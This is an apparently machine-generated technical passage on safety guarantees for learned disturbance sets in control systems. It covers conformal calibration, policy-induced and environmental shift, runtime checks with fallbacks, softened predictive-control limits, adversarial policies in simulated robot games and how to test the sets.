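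A rate limit that is too tight excludes sequences that occur in practice. At the entrance to the bridge, the strongest possible gust rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in one step, so a rate limit of 0.1 would rule out the most dangerous moment of the trip. The limit is also hard to estimate from a log, because the difference between two successive residuals includes noise from three measurements. With sensor noise of up to 0.05, a constant wind can appear to change by 0.15 per step.

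## What happens when a disturbance falls outside the set?

Suppose the learned set for the bridge is ±0.2 but gusts reach 0.4. The design allows for an error of 0.4 and accepts planned offsets of up to 0.6. If gusts of 0.4 keep blowing in the same direction, the error approaches 0.8 and the car can end up 1.4 from the middle of the lane. It then exceeds the limit by 0.4, which is the amount by which the set understates the gusts, divided by 1 − 0.5:

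(0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A single oversized gust does less harm. It pushes the error at most 0.2 beyond what the design allowed for, and the steering halves this excess at every step.

### Bounded and unrecoverable losses

A gust outside the set can push the car out of its lane, but the steering always works to shrink the error, so the car comes back when the wind drops. Control engineers call this property input-to-state stability. The system's distance from its target is at most the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest disturbance so far.

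Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*, point out that when inputs are limited and disturbances are not, this property generally requires a system that is stable without any control. An unstable system with limited inputs can pass a point of no return. Take

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 0.3

If the designer assumes |w| ≤ 0.1, the controller can keep |x| ≤ 1 forever, because 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. The table shows what one gust does at x = 1 if the air is calm afterwards and the controller pushes back as hard as it can.

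| Gust | State after the gust | Next two states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.78 | Stays within the limit |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.38, 1.36 | Recovers slowly |
| 0.7 | 1.60 | 1.62, 1.64 | Never recovers |

Beyond 1.5, even the largest input cannot overcome the system's own growth. Nonlinear systems can have similar thresholds. In the earlier example of a disturbance that grows with the square of the error, the error bound shrinks if it starts below 0.724 but can grow without limit if it starts above that. An engineer should therefore find out how far the system is from such a threshold before deciding how much coverage is enough.

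### A new controller meets new disturbances

A controller designed with a learned set can change the system's behaviour enough to push disturbances outside that set, which is called policy-induced shift. Suppose a log recorded at 50 km/h contains gusts with an effect of up to 0.1, and this effect grows with the square of the car's speed. A controller that minimises travel time may choose 70 km/h because the small set makes that speed appear safe. At 70 km/h, the same wind has an effect of up to 0.196, and the error can approach 0.39 instead of 0.2. Optimisation makes this shift more likely because it favours any behaviour that improves the objective and that the set appears to permit.

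Collecting new data doesn't automatically solve the problem. The log from 70 km/h gives a larger set, which may make the controller slow down. The set is then too large for the lower speed. An engineer can break this cycle by freezing the controller before recording the calibration runs.

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, calibrate twice, the second time on runs under the new controller:

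1. Record whole runs and score each by its largest model error, the difference between the true and predicted rates of change. The conformal threshold for these scores is q.
2. Choose a barrier function h, which is zero or positive at safe states, and design a controller that satisfies

   (∂h/∂x) · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) − ‖∂h/∂x‖ q ≥ 0

   where f̂ is the learned model and γ limits how fast h may fall. The last term reserves enough margin for any model error up to q.
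3. An approximate barrier function may miss this condition by a small amount at some states. Run the new controller, record the largest shortfall in each run, and compute a second conformal threshold, p.

If the two thresholds have permitted failure probabilities δ₁ and δ₂, then with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ the whole run satisfies

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) e^(−γt) − (p/γ)(1 − e^(−γt))

With γ = 2, p = 0.1 and a starting value of h = 0.5, this lower bound drops below zero after 1.2 seconds and approaches −0.05. Hsu and Tsukamoto note that the result guarantees safety only if the bound stays at or above zero.

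The second calibration measures the shortfall in the barrier condition rather than the model error. The threshold q still comes from the earlier runs, and Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the model errors in those runs are exchangeable with the errors under the new controller. Policy-induced shift breaks that assumption. To relax it, they suggest weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new one. Its coverage can drop by at most a weighted average of how much the distribution of scores changes when the new run is swapped with each calibration run. If no swap changes any probability by more than 3 percentage points, 95% coverage falls to no lower than 92%. An engineer will rarely know these changes in advance.

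A more direct remedy is to apply the second calibration to the model error itself. The engineer freezes the new controller, records fresh runs and recomputes q. If the new value is no larger than the one used in the design, the margin is sufficient at the stated probability. Otherwise the engineer has to redesign the controller and record more runs. Each attempt could pass by luck, so the engineer has to divide the permitted failure probability among the attempts.

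The published tests are simulations of four systems. In one, a car must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The controller with the margin q stayed safe for five seconds from 30 starting states, while a controller without the margin came too close. The paper gives q for each system but no value for the second threshold, so the simulations don't show how much the second calibration adds.

### The environment changes

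Disturbances can also change while the controller stays the same, as when a storm arrives or traffic becomes denser. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (*When Environments Shift*, 2026) plan a vehicle's path among other road users whose behaviour may differ from the training data. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, indicates which conditions apply, and they train a diffusion model to learn how prediction errors depend on it. During operation, the vehicle measures this quantity, generates synthetic errors for the current conditions and computes a conformal threshold C from them.

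The synthetic errors won't match the real ones exactly, so Rahaman and colleagues enlarge the threshold:

C_robust = C + Δ(r)

Here r is an upper limit on the distance between the real and synthetic distributions of scores. In the experiments, this distance is the furthest any score has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the increase Δ(r) equals r.

In the bridge example, a set calibrated for 95% coverage is ±0.38. If a storm raises the largest gust from 0.4 to 0.5, each score has to move by at most 0.1.

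| Assumed limit r | Set | Coverage in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.38 | 76% |
| 0.05 | ±0.43 | 86% |
| 0.1 | ±0.48 | 96% |

The guarantee therefore depends on choosing r large enough. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing r requires prior knowledge of the new conditions. They estimate r from a few real trajectories, or from how accurately the diffusion model predicts noise on held-out data. For conditions without data, they combine data from the most similar known conditions. That is reasonable if conditions vary smoothly, but it could badly underestimate r for a new kind of disturbance. The safety proof also assumes that the predictive controller has a feasible plan at every step, which becomes less likely as the sets grow.

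Tests of the method used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten shifted environments. The diffusion model was trained on data from five of these environments, and the other five were new to it. When the vehicle planned only once, at the start, a fixed calibration set led to frequent safety violations. Synthetic data without the extra margin also led to some violations. With the margin, safety was near-perfect and coverage reached the 90% target in all ten environments. But the shifts were mild. Obstacle speeds, which originally ranged from 0.5 to 1.0, rose by only 0.05, and four of the five new environments lay between ones used for training.

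The method needs more computing time because it generates new samples at every step. Rahaman and colleagues report less than 0.5 seconds per step with 500 to 1,000 samples, compared with 0.042 seconds for the controller alone. The simulated vehicle takes a step every 0.125 seconds, so an average near 0.5 seconds would be too slow. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work the case where other road users react to the vehicle, a form of policy-induced shift.

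A controller's sensitivity determines how much a given shift costs. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, bound the expected loss when the distribution of disturbance sequences moves by at most ρ:

expected loss after the shift ≤ expected loss before + L(K)ρ

L(K) is the most that the loss under controller K can change per unit change in the disturbance sequence. If the loss is the size of the car's final error, L(K) is at most 1.15 for steering that halves the error at each step, and at most 2.29 for steering that removes a tenth of it. The same change in the wind can therefore change the final error about twice as much under the slower steering.

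The bound can be loose. If the wind shifts every gust by 0.1 for 20 steps, ρ is 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. With the faster steering, the bound then allows the expected error to rise by 0.52, but the real increase is at most 0.2. The bound is also on average loss, so it doesn't show that the car stays in its lane. Herceg and Antunes add a term for finite training data, and their full guarantee holds for an average over a learned distribution of controllers.

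### An opponent who looks for gaps

Past data are a poor guide to what an attacker will do. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes attacks on policies for simulated humanoid robots that compete in games such as a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. The policies had learned through self-play, in which a policy trains against versions of itself. The researchers kept each victim policy fixed and trained an opponent against it, using the same learning algorithm and less than 3% of the victim's training time steps.

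The new opponents reliably beat most of the victims. In the penalty shootout, and in a game where a blocker tries to stop a runner, the opponent lay on the ground in positions that caused the victim to act badly. It never stood up or touched the victim. In sumo, where a fallen player loses, the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring.

In the first two games, the opponent applied no force, so a disturbance set that limited only its pushes would have contained everything it did. The harmful input was the victim's observation of the opponent's body. To confirm this, the researchers gave the victim a fixed, ordinary position for the opponent instead of the real one. This masked victim won less often against normal opponents but was far more robust to the adversarial ones. An engineer who learns W only from force residuals would miss such an attack, even if W covered every past force.

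The researchers then retrained the victim for 20 million time steps, with half the games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. The retrained policy withstood that adversary and played only slightly worse in normal games. But when they repeated the attack, they found another opponent that beat it. This one tripped the victim instead of flailing on the ground, which Gleave takes as a sign that the retrained policy was meaningfully more robust. Adding known attacks to the data helps, but the resulting set still covers only the attacks found so far.

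### Checking the set during operation

A controller can compare each new residual with its disturbance set and respond when they disagree. Fisac and colleagues show how much warning such a check can give. If the disturbance is inside its bound now, it stays inside for at least

Δt = m / ((L_d + L_D) C)

Here m is the distance from the disturbance to the edge of the bound. L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and the bound change with the state, and C limits how fast the state changes over time. Suppose the disturbance is 0.5 m/s² from the edge of a bound that is the same everywhere. If the disturbance changes by at most 1 m/s² per metre and the vehicle moves at up to 0.5 m/s, the bound stays valid for at least one second.

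Their framework updates its Gaussian process model in batches and checks incoming measurements between updates. When confidence in the bound falls to a chosen minimum, the safety controller takes over while the vehicle is still well inside the safe set. The level-set result described earlier shows that the guarantee can then hold even if the model is partly wrong.

In the experiment described at the start, this check kept the quadrotor away from the fan. The warning formula did not strictly apply, because it assumes that the disturbance at each state never changes, and switching on a fan changes it. The quadrotor stayed safe because it took new measurements and could move to calmer air away from the fan, which it could not do in a storm that covered the whole area.

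Noise and permitted misses make the check slower. If the set has 95% coverage, a single miss is not enough to raise an alarm. With independent gusts, four or more misses in 20 steps would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so four is a sensible threshold. If a car enters the bridge with the sheltered set of ±0.095, about 75% of gusts fall outside it, and the alarm takes about five steps on average. The error can reach 0.775 by then. An alarm that also uses the size of a miss is faster, because a single gust of 0.3 is strong evidence against a limit of 0.1.

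### Keeping a fallback within reach

The check is useful only if the controller can still act safely when the check raises an alarm. A designer can arrange this with a small learned set for normal driving and a larger, cautious set for emergencies. On the bridge, these could be ±0.2 and ±0.4, and the controller's fallback would be to move the planned path towards the middle of the lane after the first gust above 0.2.

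| Gusts since the alarm, including the one that triggered it | Largest error | Largest safe offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Many | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The car can therefore drive with an offset of up to 0.4 if it detects the first large gust immediately and can move its planned path by 0.1 per step. Relying on the small set alone would allow an offset of 0.6, while always designing for the large set would allow only 0.2. If the car detects the gust one step late, the normal offset must be at most 0.3.

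Fisac and colleagues choose the fallback action predicted to raise the safety value most, rather than the smallest correction that would keep it from falling. This leaves more room for error if the model is wrong.

### Softened limits for disturbances of any size

A large disturbance can also leave a predictive controller without a feasible plan. Designers usually address this by penalizing violations of the state limits instead of forbidding them. But many designs still require the plan to end in a particular set, and a large enough disturbance can make that impossible too.

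Köhler and Zeilinger relax the starting point of the plan instead. The controller chooses a nominal state x̄ that has a feasible plan, and minimises

cost of the plan from x̄ + λV(x, x̄)

V measures the distance between the real state x and x̄, and the weight λ sets how heavily the controller penalizes that distance. If a gust carries the car to 1.3, the controller can plan from 1.0 and apply the first input of that plan. In a stable system, two trajectories with the same inputs converge, so the real state moves towards the planned one. If the gap halves at each step, it falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and then 0.075.

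They prove input-to-state stability for disturbances of any size, along with a bound on the total violation:

Σ dist(x_k, X)² ≤ c₁ dist(x₀, F)² + c₂/λ + c₃ Σ ‖w_k‖²

X contains the states within the limits, and F contains the states from which an ordinary predictive controller has a plan. The bound's constants don't depend on the weight λ, so the engineer can make λ large to preserve normal performance without weakening the bound. Köhler and Zeilinger describe the bound as largely qualitative because its constants are hard to calculate. The bound limits the total violation but doesn't rule out a collision.

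In a simulation of four connected water tanks, the disturbances gradually increased and then fell to zero. The ordinary controller soon had no feasible plan, and a version with soft state limits failed later, but the new controller worked throughout. It took an average of 15.5 milliseconds per step, versus 13.0 for the ordinary one. In a separate test on a mass and spring, the only alternative that worked from very distant starting states had a 16% higher control cost than the new method under ordinary conditions.

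The main restriction is that the system must be stable without control. For an unstable system, the method works only if the inputs can exceed their limits, which is often impossible with real motors and steering systems. Köhler and Zeilinger also describe a version that guarantees that the system stays within the limits for disturbances up to a chosen size, and remains feasible for larger ones. A learned set could supply that size. If a disturbance then fell outside the set, the system might exceed the limits, but the controller could still act.

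### Testing a learned set

A random split of the log is a weak test because it puts gusts recorded seconds apart in both the training and test data. Holding out whole conditions, such as days, vehicles or routes, is a better test, but the number of held-out conditions limits what it can establish. If a set reaches its target coverage on all 20 of 20 independent held-out days, it could still fail on up to 14% of days, at 95% confidence. Holding out the most severe conditions is a harder test than holding out conditions that lie between those in the training data. Most of the new environments in the study by Rahaman and colleagues were of the easier, in-between kind.

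The engineer should also count misses separately in each region. Ten bridge gusts are enough to reveal a large error. If the true coverage there is 50%, at least three of the ten fall outside the set 95% of the time, compared with 1% of the time if coverage is 95%. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 95% with similar reliability takes about 300 independent gusts.

Because of policy-induced shift, the final test should use complete runs with the controller that will be deployed. For each run, the engineer can record whether any disturbance left the set and whether the system broke a limit.

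| | Limits met | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| All disturbances inside W | The design works as intended | The model, software or proof has a fault |
| Some disturbance outside W | The system had room to spare | The set was too small for this run |

An engineer who records only broken limits can miss a bad disturbance set. Rahaman and colleagues found that continual replanning reduced collisions even when coverage deteriorated, so a controller can pass a safety test with a set that would lead to failure in a tighter space. Showing that violations are rare also takes many runs. For 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 breaks a limit, an engineer needs 2,995 independent runs without a violation.

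The engineer has to test rare combinations deliberately, for example by switching on a fan or adding artificial forces beyond the set, to see whether the alarm and fallback work in time. If the system could face an opponent, Gleave recommends training an adversary against the finished policy, as Pinto and colleagues did. The engineer has to repeat this attack whenever the policy changes.
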